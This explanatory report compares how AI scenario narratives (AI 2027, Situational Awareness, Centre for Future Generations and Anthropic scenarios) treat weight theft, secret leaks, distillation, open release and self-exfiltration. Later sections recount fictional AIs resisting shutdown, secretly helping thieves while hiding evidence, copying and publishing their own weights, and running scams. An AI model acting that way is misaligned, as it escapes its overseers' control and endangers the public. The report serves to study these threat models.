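# Weight theft as the main route of proliferation in AI scenario narratives

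## What are model weights, and by what routes can an AI capability spread?

Weight theft is the unauthorised copying of a trained AI model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who has the weights and enough computers can run the model. In several widely read accounts of the coming years of AI, a rival state, usually China, keeps up with the leading American developers mainly by using spies to steal the weights or the unpublished methods behind them. The best known are Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024), a series of essays, and AI 2027, a story with dated events that a small group of forecasters published in April 2025. Capability can also spread between developers without spying, sometimes legally.

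### A model as a file

A modern language model is a neural network, a very long series of multiplications and additions that turns a piece of text into a prediction of what comes next. The program that does the arithmetic is fairly short. The model's skill lies in the numbers it multiplies by, which are set during training rather than chosen by programmers. In training, a computer repeatedly runs text through the network, measures how wrong each prediction was, and shifts every number slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller.

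After training, a model's weights are stored in a file. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which is also the size that *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to AI 2027, uses for a frontier model (one at or near the highest capability that exists at the time). The file can be copied without removing the original, and the copy works exactly as well.

Producing the weights is the expensive part. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4 required thousands of GPU-years (a GPU is the kind of chip that AI runs on), a reported $78 million in training costs and, by rumour, more than ten terabytes of training data. Google's Gemini Ultra cost nearly $200 million to train. Both models date from 2023, and a later RAND study, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), estimates that training compute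 at the frontier grows roughly fivefold a year. Sella Nevo, lead author on the 2024 study, estimated in the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* that stealing weights saves the thief at least hundreds of millions of dollars, and probably a lot more once talent and infrastructure are counted.

The thief still needs compute to run the model, which is called inference. The model produces its answer in tokens, fragments of words that average about three-quarters of a word each. Each token takes another pass through the network, on chips with enough memory to hold the network. RAND estimated the cost at under half a cent per thousand tokens. At that price a million dollars, which is very little next to the cost of a training run, buys at least 200 billion tokens. But the cost grows with use, and a state that wanted a stolen model to do the work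 of a large research staff would need data centres to run it. The thief also needs the architecture, the plan of the network that the weights fit into. RAND thought a thief might work this out from the structure of the weights, and the plan is small enough for an engineer to memorise and take out of the building.

### Six routes

Weight theft is the simplest case. In AI 2027, Chinese intelligence copies the best American model off its servers in early 2027. The real cases RAND cites are less dramatic. It counted one, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day got out irreversibly. Meta's language model leaked online in early 2023, and a model by the French company Mistral leaked in January 2024. Whoever obtains the weights has the finished model and, according to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, can run it, train it further and profit from it without doing any research.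 The new holder must still supply the chips. The weights may reveal some of the methods used to make them, but they don't show how to build the next model.

A leak of algorithmic secrets gives the receiver a method but not a trained model. These secrets, which RAND calls algorithmic insights, are unpublished techniques for building better models or building them more cheaply. According to figures used by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, the compute that language models needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023, so a developer whose methods are two years out of date needs about eight times the chips for the same result. Secrets are also small, and experts at RAND's workshop in May 2025 remarked that an idea as important as the attention mechanism, the core of the network design behind today's language models, could leak through an overheard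 phone call or a chat at a party. The receiver can reuse the method in every model it builds afterwards, which is why the RAND study rates some secrets above any single model's weights. But it still has to find the chips, data and engineers and do the training, so a poorly equipped thief might only be able to sell the method.

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. A company might open accounts with a competitor's chatbot, put millions of questions to it and train its own model on the replies. The trained model imitates the behaviour shown in the replies, and the company never obtains the competitor's weights. It does need a model of its own to train, the compute for the training, and access to the competitor's model while it collects the replies. Developers also distil their own large models into smaller and cheaper ones, so the technique is not suspicious in itself.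 RAND's 2026 study mentions distillation from reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem at length before answering) as one of the methods behind the strong results of the Chinese company DeepSeek on comparatively little compute. The 2024 study lists distillation among its 38 ways of attacking model weights, because it covers "mimicry" as well as theft. This report treats distillation as a separate route, because securing the server that holds the weights would not by itself prevent it.

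In an open-weight release, the developer publishes a model's weights and anyone can download them. DeepSeek does this, and Dean wrote in April 2025 that it had brought the best openly available models closer to those of the leading American companies. The downloader gets what a weight thief gets, a finished model that needs only chips to run. But the developer decides which model to publish and when, and may keep its best one private. A release can't be undone, and RAND points out that guarding particular copies of a public model is pointless.

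Independent replication is the slow route. A developer trains its own model to the same standard without the leader's weights, secrets or outputs, as Google did with Gemini Ultra after OpenAI released GPT-4, and ends up with both the model and the know-how. It seldom starts from nothing, since much of the field's basic knowledge is published and rivals often discover the same techniques separately. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that some innovations give their inventor an advantage of only weeks, while others might give one that lasts for years.

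The sixth route needs no human recipient, because a model might copy itself out. Dean calls this self-exfiltration and defines it as an AI making a copy of itself on any storage outside the buildings where its overseers meant it to stay. In AI 2027, the company's safety team finds in January 2027 that its new model, Agent-2, could probably hack into other servers, install copies of itself there and avoid detection. AI 2027 adds that this finding about ability leaves open whether the model would "want" to do so. The escaped copy would be the complete model, but it would have to find its own compute on machines that somebody else pays for.

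Actual developers use more than one route. DeepSeek, for example, has used distillation and published weights, as described above, and has also devised its own methods. A company may well have acquired a capability by several routes, which makes it harder to tell how much of its progress any one of them explains.

### RAND's scale of attackers and defences

Whether a theft succeeds depends on how capable the attacker is. RAND's 2024 study sorts attackers into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, and matches them with five security levels, SL1 to SL5. It draws on interviews with 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. Discussions of weight theft now commonly use this scale, and AI 2027 uses it in its story.

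| Attacker class | Team | Budget for the operation | Duration | Matching security level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One person with some professional expertise | Up to $1,000 | Several days | SL1: can likely thwart OC1 |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable professional | Up to $10,000 | Several weeks | SL2: can likely thwart most of OC2 |
| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with far less money but real access | Up to $1 million | Several months | SL3: can likely thwart OC3 |
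| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from varied professions, with state resources | Up to $10 million | A year | SL4: can likely thwart most of OC4 |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of what is public, with state resources | Up to $1 billion | Years | SL5: could plausibly be claimed to thwart most of OC5 |

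The budget grows tenfold from OC1 to OC2, a hundredfold from OC2 to OC3, tenfold from OC3 to OC4 and a hundredfold from OC4 to OC5. OC4 and OC5 both describe states, and the gap between them largely reflects priority, since the top cyber powers can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year but only a handful at OC5. Whether a given level of security would stop China from stealing a model therefore depends a good deal on how much priority China gives to stealing it. RAND also makes a weaker claim for SL5 than for the lower levels, saying only that one could plausibly argue the system would hold.

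RAND describes the classes as thresholds on a continuum and its security benchmarks as less than a compliance standard, but they are precise enough to check a story against. AI 2027 puts its fictional American company at SL2 in early 2026 and at SL3 by the middle of that year, so a reader can tell that the company is not safe from a foreign intelligence service.

Dean needed a stricter scale for the supplement, so he split the existing one in two. His weights security levels (WSL1 to WSL5) require a 95% chance of stopping the matching class of attacker from stealing a frontier model in under two months. His secrets security levels (SSL1 to SSL5) require the same chance of limiting the loss to one kilobyte of the most important ten kilobytes of a company's ideas from the past month. Secrets are much harder to protect. Dean compares one kilobyte a month with two terabytes for the weights and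 calls the difference about a millionfold, though his own figures make it nearer two billionfold. Two terabytes is not hard to move either if nobody monitors the traffic, because over sixty days it comes to roughly 390 kilobytes a second, which an ordinary home connection can often manage.

The 2026 RAND study makes a similar split, with "insight security levels" for the methods. It also uses the abbreviation WSL, but only to mean the 2024 levels, without Dean's two-month and 95% criteria.

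### Who wrote the two main texts

Aschenbrenner posted *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page series of essays, in June 2024. He had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people, and had since founded an investment firm focused on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work. *Situational Awareness* argues that AGI by 2027 is "strikingly plausible" and recommends what the American government and AI companies should do about it, including how they should guard their work. Axios, in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024), found it a useful synthesis of high-level talk in Silicon Valley but warned that it relies on "lots of speculation and projection".

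AI 2027 is a fictional scenario published by a nonprofit called the AI Futures Project. SHRM, the American association for human resources staff, lists its publication date as April 3, 2025. AI 2027 credits the content to Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who had written an earlier scenario in 2021; Eli Lifland, a forecaster with a strong competitive record; Thomas Larsen, who founded the Center for AI Policy; and Romeo Dean, then a Harvard student. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote their text to make it more readable. The story follows two invented companies, OpenBrain in the United States and DeepCent in China, month by month until it splits into two endings, a "race" and a "slowdown".

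AI 2027 says that it is not a recommendation and that "Our goal is predictive accuracy." The team wrote it one period at a time, discarded a first version and started again, and drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. In November 2025 they added a note saying that 2027 had been their single most likely year for AGI when they published, and that their median estimates had been somewhat later. Similarly, a story has to choose one thing to happen next even when its writers think several are possible, so the theft in AI 2027 doesn't by itself show how probable the team thought it was. They did include it in a forecast, though, so a reader can fairly ask for the evidence behind it. Aschenbrenner's essays are warnings and call for a slightly different test, because a warning can be worth heeding even if the danger is unlikely.

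Both texts have China draw on American work through espionage, when it could instead have downloaded an open model, distilled a closed one or trained its own. Why do both use theft, and how does that choice affect how close the race becomes in these accounts and what security policy readers take away from them?

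## What happens in AI 2027 when China steals a model?

In AI 2027, China steals the weights of one American model, Agent-2, in February 2027. By then Chinese spies have worked for years inside OpenBrain, the leading American company in the story, and they keep passing algorithmic secrets to Beijing for about six months after the theft. China decides to steal the weights too when AI models begin to speed up AI research, because the owner of the best model can then develop the next one faster.

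### China expects one chance

At the end of 2025, OpenBrain has a public model, Agent-0, and is working on a better one, Agent-1, trained mainly to help with AI research. Other American companies are three to nine months behind. By early 2026, Agent-1 lets OpenBrain make as much algorithmic progress in a week as it would in a week and a half without AI. AI 2027 calls this an "AI R&D progress multiplier" of 1.5. The multiplier applies only to algorithmic progress, which makes up about half of AI progress, with the other half coming from more compute.

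In AI 2027, the worst leak OpenBrain has to fear in early 2025 is of its algorithmic secrets. A year later, China could do its research nearly 50% faster if it stole Agent-1's weights. OpenBrain isn't ready for that, with about 3,000 employees and only SL2 security. According to the scenario's footnotes, about 5% of the staff work on security and are very good at it, but they mostly can't introduce rules that would slow down the research. By mid-2026 OpenBrain has reached SL3, still a level or two short of what would stop a foreign intelligence service.

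In AI 2027, China has about 12% of the world's AI compute in mid-2026. Its chips are a mix of smuggled chips, older imports and Chinese-made chips about three years behind the best. Together they equal about three million H100s (the Nvidia chip that AI companies commonly used in 2024), twice as many as a year before. China's DeepCent is about six months behind OpenBrain. The General Secretary, who used to be suspicious of software companies, brings Chinese AI research under state control. The companies first share ideas and later weights, and over 80% of new chips go to a huge data centre at the Tianwan nuclear power plant. Concentrating chips there helps with the shortage, but DeepCent's models are weaker than OpenBrain's and speed up its research less, so China keeps falling behind on methods.

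Chinese intelligence therefore steps up its plans to steal OpenBrain's weights. Copying several terabytes from a well-guarded server is a much bigger job than the steady theft of secrets its spies already carry out. The Chinese hackers think they can do it with the spies' help, but perhaps only once, since OpenBrain would notice and tighten its security. The leadership has to choose between stealing Agent-1 now and waiting for a better model, which OpenBrain might by then protect too well to steal.

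AI 2027 doesn't calculate whether China does better to steal Agent-1 early or wait for Agent-2, but its multipliers allow a rough estimate. If China had stolen Agent-1 in July 2026 and done research 1.5 times as fast until February 2027, it would have gained three and a half months of progress. Agent-2 has a multiplier of 3, so it would give China an extra month and a half of progress each month compared with Agent-1, and China would recover what it lost by waiting in a little over two months. But the latest version of Agent-1 has a multiplier of 2 by January 2027. If the July version had been that good, China would need seven months to make up for the wait, which is a very long time in this scenario. Both figures assume that the later theft succeeds. They also assume that China gets as much out of the model as OpenBrain does, which it doesn't, because it has less compute. China's leaders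 face a dilemma only because they believe they'll get one chance. If they could steal twice, they would take Agent-1 first and Agent-2 when it was ready.

### The theft and the American response

In AI 2027, China waits before stealing a model. In January 2027 OpenBrain has Agent-2, which triples the speed of its research, and keeps it for internal use. The company cites the model's dangers, though it also wants to concentrate on its own research. Only about 250 people know what Agent-2 can fully do, 200 of them at OpenBrain and 50 in the government. Some of them are spies, and the count leaves out the governments they report to. The main text refers to "legions" of Chinese spies, but a footnote puts the number at several, often people whom China can pressure because their families live there. The footnote is probably closer to what the forecasters had in mind, since they credit the fun parts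 of the story to Scott Alexander, and "legions" may be one of them.

In February OpenBrain shows Agent-2 to the American government. Officials care most about its hacking ability. One copy is slightly worse than the best human hackers, but thousands of copies can look for weaknesses at the same time. AI moves from fifth to second on the administration's priority list. Someone suggests nationalising OpenBrain, but the President's advisers from the tech industry oppose it, and he only adds security requirements to the company's contract with the Department of Defense.

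In AI 2027, the Chinese leadership recognizes the importance of Agent-2 and orders its spies and hackers to steal the weights. They use the access of an OpenBrain employee, who may be helping willingly, under coercion or unknowingly. The active phase of the operation takes less than two hours. Early one morning, a copy of Agent-1 that monitors the company's network traffic detects an unusual transfer. It alerts OpenBrain's leaders, who tell the White House, and the signs point clearly to a state. The alarm doesn't prevent the theft, so China gets the model, but because the theft is detected so quickly, China has used up its one chance.

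The White House puts military and intelligence staff on OpenBrain's security team. Their first task is to prevent further weight thefts. The President also authorises cyberattacks to sabotage DeepCent. By now 40% of China's AI compute is at Tianwan, where the Chinese have cut outside connections and kept the teams separate from each other. The attacks do no serious immediate damage. Both countries move forces around Taiwan, which makes more than 80% of America's AI chips.

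DeepCent has to get the stolen model to run well on a mix of chips that don't always work together easily. Agent-2 is good at that kind of engineering, and after about a month DeepCent's chips are nearly as busy as the American ones, though DeepCent still has only about half of OpenBrain's compute.

### One model, but years of secrets

The model China steals, Agent-2, remains OpenBrain's best for about a month. In March 2027 OpenBrain uses thousands of copies of Agent-2 to produce Agent-3, which writes code better than any human. OpenBrain also keeps training Agent-2 and updates its weights every day, but China has the version from the day of the theft and must do any further training itself. By August DeepCent has done some of this training.

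China never obtains Agent-3's weights, mainly because OpenBrain closes many of its data centres' fast internet connections after the theft. By May American officials are satisfied that the weights are safe for now. They still worry about algorithmic secrets, because OpenBrain's employees work in an ordinary San Francisco office, and they go to parties and share houses with people from other AI companies. The government demands security clearances for everyone who works on the models, and some foreigners and people with suspect political views lose their places. OpenBrain also pushes out employees who sympathise with concerns about AI safety, because it fears they might talk to the press or the public.

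One spy still gets through OpenBrain's security. *AI 2027* specifies that the spy isn't a Chinese national and suggests possible motives, such as blackmail, sympathy with the Chinese government or a mistaken belief that the secrets are going to another country. The spy tells Beijing what Agent-3 can do and how OpenBrain designed it, and passes on the plans for Agent-4. In August 2027 the White House orders wiretaps on OpenBrain's employees and catches the spy. According to the story, the Chinese "will have to train their own models" from then on. Some of their leaders want to try again to steal weights, perhaps by physically entering a data centre, while others want to act against Taiwan.

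The theft of Agent-2 is one operation in years of spying, and it doesn't give China a regular supply of American models. Chinese intelligence would already have been keeping up with OpenBrain's secrets, and sometimes its code, before it stole the weights. DeepCent also remains a serious developer throughout. It was only six months behind before the theft and has its own new models in both endings. In the slowdown ending, security in both countries is so strong by December 2027 that neither can do much to the other by hacking, and the race depends on who has more compute.

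Russia tries to steal Agent-2 at about the same time as China but fails because it has waited too long and hasn't placed its people in useful positions. China took the same risk by holding out for a better model. Russian spies regularly steal algorithmic secrets from American companies, but Russia has no notable project of its own to use them in.

Capability also spreads without theft. In early 2026 several models by other developers match or beat Agent-0, and one of them has open weights. OpenBrain responds by releasing Agent-1, which it has been using internally for months. The open-weights model is therefore about as good as the one OpenBrain has just replaced, and a rival who wanted the best model would still have to get it some other way. In July 2027 the other American companies release models that come close to what OpenBrain had in January. This puts them about half a year behind,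 roughly as far as DeepCent was in mid-2026, and AI 2027 doesn't attribute their progress to theft.

For a while, America's allies have less access to OpenBrain's models than China does. OpenBrain had promised to let Britain's AI Security Institute see its models before deployment, but the company counts only external release as deployment, so the British learn nothing about Agent-3. In August the White House gives the allies some information and limited access to a few copies of the model, hoping for their goodwill in a possible conflict with China. The allies can query the model but don't get its weights.

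AI 2027 also considers whether a model might escape on its own. In August 2027, American intelligence agencies worry that an AI might get out and ally itself with a foreign enemy. Agent-4, which secretly works against OpenBrain, has a reason to leave, but it stays in the data centre because it will get to design its successor if it keeps the company's trust, and because an escape would probably be discovered eventually. AI 2027 treats staying as more likely but acknowledges that this could be wrong, for instance if the AI found it hard to make its successor share its goals.

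### When would this happen now?

The authors' median dates were already later than the story's when it was published, and they then moved later still. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (AI Futures Project, 2026) lists the estimates that Kokotajlo, the lead author, has given over the years. While the team was writing, his median for an intelligence explosion moved from 2027 to 2028. His median for AGI, a different event, was the end of 2029 in August 2025 and December 2030 by January 2026. Lifland's median for a superhuman coder, which the story has in March 2027, was 2030 at publication. In July 2025 the team added a note to AI 2027 saying that changes to their forecast had made the median a year and a half later, though they still considered 2027 a serious possibility.

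The trend then reversed. In February 2026 the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable progress was about 65% as fast as in the story. In August Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put the figure at about 70% to 90%, depending on which measures one includes and how one combines them. They calculated that at 75%, the leading company would have an "automated coder" in mid-2027, meaning an AI so useful that the company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. At 60%, which Kokotajlo also considered, it would have one in early 2028. These forecasts assume that AI advances as fast as the technology allows and that no government slows it down. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project published another update, titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All".

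The August update gives no new date for the theft. If events after the story's publication in April 2025 unfold at 75% of its pace, the February 2027 date moves to about autumn 2027. The authors' range of 70% to 90% gives a date between about May and December of that year. But this only estimates when a model like Agent-2 might exist. China's decision to steal it and the company's ability to stop the theft don't have to follow the same timetable.

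The authors therefore also checked the mid-2026 chapter, which sets up the theft, against what had actually happened, and called it "more of a miss" than the chapter before it. They said they weren't China experts, but thought they would probably have heard if the Chinese government had merged the country's AI projects and made compute a high priority. China's 12% share of world compute still seemed reasonable to them, and the six-month gap seemed about right. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI models into one score, Chinese models were about four months behind. The authors suspected the true gap was larger, because a four-month gap would mean China already had a model as good as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, and they didn't think it did.

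They also thought that the leading companies hadn't earned the SL3 rating that OpenBrain has in the story by then, because OpenAI and Anthropic couldn't yet secure themselves against current AI agents, which don't clearly fit any class of attacker on RAND's scale. They added that things might look better if one considered only the protection of the weights. Their grade is therefore weak evidence about weight theft in particular, but it suggests that a real OpenBrain would have been no harder to steal from in mid-2026 than the fictional one. They saw no sign yet of the Chinese national effort that drives the theft in the story.

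## Is weight theft also the main route in Situational Awareness and other scenarios?

In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner worries more about the theft of algorithmic secrets than the theft of weights, at least in the years before AGI. He calls failure to protect the secrets "probably the most likely way" for China to stay competitive. He also describes a weight theft much like the one in AI 2027. He fears this event most, but thinks it will only matter much once a model can do AI research by itself. Other scenarios rely less on theft. In several, capability spreads because companies hire each other's staff, publish their models or distil a competitor's models.

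### What a stolen method is worth

In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner values secrets by how much compute they save. He assumes that better methods cut the compute needed for a given result by about half an order of magnitude a year, or roughly a factor of three. A rival two years behind in methods would then need ten times as many chips to keep up, and one four years behind would need a hundred times as many. He expects American companies to be "years ahead" if they keep their secrets, so he values secrecy at 10 to 100 times more compute. The lower figure is close to the eightfold advantage that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' estimate gives for a two-year lead. At their rate, a hundredfold advantage would take nearly four and a half years to build up, though Aschenbrenner also expects gains from making trained models more useful, which would shorten that.

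He compares this with American export controls, which he thinks make compute perhaps three times as expensive for Chinese companies. By his numbers, one year's worth of leaked methods would cancel that out.

Some secrets matter even more, because no amount of compute can replace them. Aschenbrenner thought that developers would soon run out of good text to train on, and that a bigger cluster wouldn't then produce a better model. The leading companies were trying to get around this "data wall" with methods such as reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and synthetic data (training material that models produce themselves). A rival without a solution would be stuck. He therefore wanted companies to protect their secrets years before they needed to protect their weights to the same standard. They were already inventing the methods for AGI in 2024, but the weights didn't exist yet.

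Situational Awareness predicted that American companies would leak the key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months, or by June 2026 at the latest. It's hard to tell whether this happened, since a copied idea leaves little trace. The short gap between Chinese and American models in mid-2026 is consistent with a leak, but Chinese companies could also have kept up by distilling American models or discovering the methods themselves.

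He also counts hiring people who know the secrets as a leak. He says a Chinese company could offer any of them $100 million to change jobs. He has heard from friends that ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, wrote to almost everyone named on Google's Gemini paper and offered them senior positions. That is hearsay, but companies often recruit from each other, and recruits bring what they know with them.

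His main historical example also concerns a method rather than a finished weapon. In 1940 the physicist Enrico Fermi found that graphite could probably serve as a moderator, the material that slows neutrons down so that a chain reaction can continue. His colleague Leo Szilard persuaded him not to publish. In Germany Walther Bothe measured graphite incorrectly, and because the Germans didn't have Fermi's figures to check against, they turned to heavy water. Aschenbrenner thinks this mistake doomed the German bomb project.

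A common objection is that stolen secrets are useless without tacit knowledge, the practical skill that researchers pick up on the job and can't easily write down. Aschenbrenner answers this in *The Free World Must Prevail*, the essay on China in Situational Awareness. He says that large training runs do take practical skill, but Chinese companies already have it because they train large models. He thinks they lack the recipe, such as the right architecture, which someone could explain in a one-hour call. This is a good answer if the secret improves a familiar recipe. It's less convincing for the new methods that are supposed to get past the data wall, because Chinese engineers would have had no practice with them.

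Aschenbrenner thinks China can supply everything else itself, and sums up its path as "outbuild the US and steal the algorithms". China can make chips at 7 nanometres, a process a few generations old, and he estimates that Nvidia's chips give two to three times more performance per dollar than Huawei's. In the past decade China has also added about as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total. So in the scenario he considers most likely, China trains its own models on its own chips, using stolen algorithms.

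### When the weights start to matter

Aschenbrenner thought that stealing GPT-4 without "the underlying recipe" would do little for China, which would have a good chatbot but wouldn't know how to build a better one. The theft probably wouldn't have saved much time either, since, according to one of his footnotes, the Chinese model Yi-Large seemed to reach GPT-4's level a bit more than a year after GPT-4's release. It would still have saved a lot of money, as Nevo pointed out, but Aschenbrenner is concerned with the military balance, which GPT-4 wouldn't have changed.

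A model that can do the work of an AI researcher is different, because it can find the missing recipe. In Aschenbrenner's worst case, China steals such a model just before an intelligence explosion and runs many copies of it. The copies improve China's methods, which leads to better models that speed up the research again. According to Situational Awareness, this would erase the whole American lead even if China had been far behind until then.

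China gains less from the theft in AI 2027 than a thief would in Situational Awareness. Agent-2 still needs human researchers, and DeepCent was already close behind. Aschenbrenner's thief could start from much further back because the model does all the research. Aschenbrenner expects the data centres that serve customers to be larger than the ones for training, and he thinks companies will be tempted to run automated researchers there too. He worries that these sites will be less well protected, which would give a thief a second place to find the weights.

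His ranking of the two thefts isn't entirely consistent. He calls stealing secrets the most likely way for China to compete, but Situational Awareness also describes theft of the AGI weights as "an even more salient path" if American security doesn't improve. In *The Project*, a later essay in Situational Awareness, he writes that private companies will already have lost their AGI weights by the time safety precautions matter. These passages fit together best if China competes by stealing secrets until AGI exists, and can then steal the model itself.

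Weight theft could also give states such as North Korea and Iran access to advanced AI. They have no leading AI companies that could use a stolen method, but they could run a finished model. Aschenbrenner imagines North Korea using millions of superintelligent AIs to develop biological weapons. Running that many would take an enormous amount of compute, so he may be overestimating how much the weights alone would help a poor country.

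In AI 2027, OpenBrain stays in private hands after the Americans discover the theft, whereas Aschenbrenner thinks the discovery of Chinese infiltration could help trigger a government AGI project, which he expects by 2027 or 2028.

Aschenbrenner discusses open release in a footnote. He opposes publishing everything, since China would then get American superintelligence for free. He also thinks people overrate open models, because only two or three developers will be able to afford to build frontier models. He expects companies to publish models that are a couple of years old. That was too pessimistic about open models. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that by July 2026 companies were already replacing expensive American models with cheaper Chinese ones. Aschenbrenner's own evidence from 2024 also pointed to open release as a route of proliferation.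 He called many Chinese models copies of American open ones, and noted that the Yi-34B model had essentially the same architecture as Meta's Llama 2.

### A stolen model that ends up public

In AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), stolen weights spread well beyond the thief. The scenario is a variation on AI 2027, written during a research training programme with help from Lifland and Kokotajlo. The two main changes are that OpenBrain has two strong American competitors only a month behind it, and that Agent-4, the model that secretly works against the company, doesn't accept being shut down.

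In early 2027 China again steals Agent-2's weights. The theft is "not subtle", and the White House responds by sending military and intelligence staff to all three American companies. DeepCent starts fine-tuning the model (training it further for its own purposes) and plans to release it as Deep-1. The scenario does not specify whether DeepCent means to publish the weights or sell access. Deep-1 next appears inside DeepCent, where it runs security, writes training code and chooses experiments. If DeepCent did release Deep-1, outsiders unaware of the theft might think a Chinese company had caught up by itself.

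The second theft, in October 2027, goes unnoticed because the stolen model, Agent-4, helps hide it. Agent-4 expects OpenBrain to shut it down. It could copy itself out, but then it would have little compute, no powerful allies and no excuse if caught. It does much of OpenBrain's cybersecurity work, so it lets the next Chinese attempt succeed and hides the evidence. China gets this second chance, which it didn't expect in AI 2027, only because a model that helps protect OpenBrain's network is plotting against the company.

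DeepCent later freezes its copies of Agent-4, but the model has already sent its weights to crypto-mining farms and small cloud providers around the world. On November 5 Agent-4 arranges for the weights to be posted on Hugging Face, GitHub, file-sharing networks and underground forums. The American authorities get them removed from the big platforms, but by then anyone with enough compute can run the model. More than a dozen countries, including Russia, India and Brazil, begin using it for low-stakes tasks. Hackers and terrorist groups start using it too. The United States offers other governments a share of 15% of its AI compute if they let inspectors check their data centres for Agent-4.

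Kokotajlo liked the scenario but thought the events after the release happened a bit too fast and ended too well. He also admitted that Agent-4 gives up too easily in the slowdown ending of AI 2027. The scenario adds little evidence that China will steal weights, since its author took the theft of Agent-2 from AI 2027. But it shows that a theft can lead to an open release, and the thief's identity hardly matters once the weights are public.

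### Stories that don't need weight theft

*It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models Like “AI 2027” Don't Include Open Source AI* criticizes AI 2027 for omitting open models even in 2028, when the public gets access to superintelligence in the slowdown ending. The one open model in AI 2027's main story plays no part in the race between America and China.

In "Decentralised Mayhem", one of the endings in *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), criminals get a powerful model through open release, without any weight theft. *Advanced AI*, a study by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, describes five scenarios with alternative endings. The scenarios differ in how fast AI progresses and how many developers control it, and aren't meant as predictions. In this ending, an American company called FrontierAI makes a breakthrough in 2027, and competitors hire away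 its researchers and learn how it was done. Four months later a company called OmniAI has a model just as good, and publishes the weights with safeguards that are meant to survive further training. By December a group of researchers has removed the safeguards without making the model worse. Criminals use it for a wave of automated hacking, and governments ban the publication of any model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The biggest public models in the story had already used ten times that many in 2026.

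In "Big AI", another of the Centre's scenarios, secrets spread between American companies as researchers change jobs for tens of millions of dollars in pay. China doesn't catch up, because export controls leave it short of chips, and training runs that take weeks in America take months there. Europe is 12 to 18 months behind.

In the scenario "Diplomacy", Nova, a publicly released FrontierAI model, exfiltrates itself in late 2027. After a user tells it to make quick profits from cryptocurrency, it copies itself to rented servers in several countries. The copies take about $140,000, mostly through scams, before investigators recognise Nova's writing style and the authorities shut them down. In one ending, "Licensed Utopia", a country outside an international AI treaty tries to steal weights in about 2032 by attacking the servers on which a company runs its model, the same weak point that Aschenbrenner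 worries about. The attack fails, but the investigation finds that two researchers have given away key algorithmic insights under blackmail, which fits Aschenbrenner's expectation that secrets are easier to get than weights.

Distillation is a major route of proliferation in *2028* (2026), a policy paper from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. In one of its two scenarios, the American government tightens export controls and obstructs distillation, and America keeps its lead. In the other it does neither, and by 2028 Chinese companies have caught up with or even overtaken American ones by getting restricted American chips through loopholes and distilling American models. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this argument, since it sells models that others might distil and competes with the Chinese companies that the controls hold back. *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI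 Competition*, published in ChinAI, a newsletter on Chinese AI, accuses the company of treating its beliefs about the competition as beyond question.

Anthropic and Aschenbrenner disagree about chips. Aschenbrenner thought China could probably make enough of them, and that leaked methods mattered more than export controls. Anthropic cites an analysis which found that Huawei will produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. It also argues that better methods can't make up for a lack of compute, because finding them takes experiments that need chips. But a thief doesn't have to repeat those experiments, so if Anthropic is right about how much compute it takes to find a new method, stealing one is more valuable to a company that is short of chips.

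### How common is weight theft?

This comparison uses a small, non-random sample. AI 2027 and Situational Awareness are the best-known texts that feature theft, and the AI Futures Project's variation comes from the same group as AI 2027. A web search for other scenarios found the Centre's study, and Anthropic's paper is included because in it China catches up without stealing weights.

| Narrative | Who gains the capability | Route | When | Do others detect it? |
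|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027 | China | Theft of Agent-2's weights, with algorithmic secrets before and after | February 2027 | Yes, almost at once |
| Situational Awareness, likeliest course | China | Theft or leak of algorithmic secrets, then its own training | By mid-2026 | Eventually |
| Situational Awareness, worst case | China | Theft of an automated AI researcher's weights | Just before the intelligence explosion, which he expects to be under way by 2028 or 2029 | Perhaps, through intelligence reports |
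| AI Futures Project's variation | China | Theft of Agent-2's weights | Early 2027 | Yes |
| AI Futures Project's variation | China | Theft of Agent-4's weights with the model's help | October 2027 | No |
| AI Futures Project's variation | More than a dozen countries, and criminals | Agent-4 publishes its own weights | November 2027 | Yes, but too late |
| Özcan and colleagues, "Decentralised Mayhem" | OmniAI, then anyone | Hired researchers bring secrets, followed by OmniAI's own training and open release | Late 2027 | Nothing is hidden |
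| Özcan and colleagues, "Big AI" | Competing American companies | Researchers change jobs | From 2025 | Nothing is hidden |
| Özcan and colleagues, "Diplomacy" | No state or company | Nova copies itself out | Late 2027 | Yes, after a delay |
| Özcan and colleagues, "Licensed Utopia" | A country outside the treaty | Blackmail for secrets, after which an attempt on the weights fails | About 2032 | Yes |
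| Anthropic, second scenario | Chinese companies | Chips obtained through loopholes, and distillation | By 2028 | Already known in 2026 |

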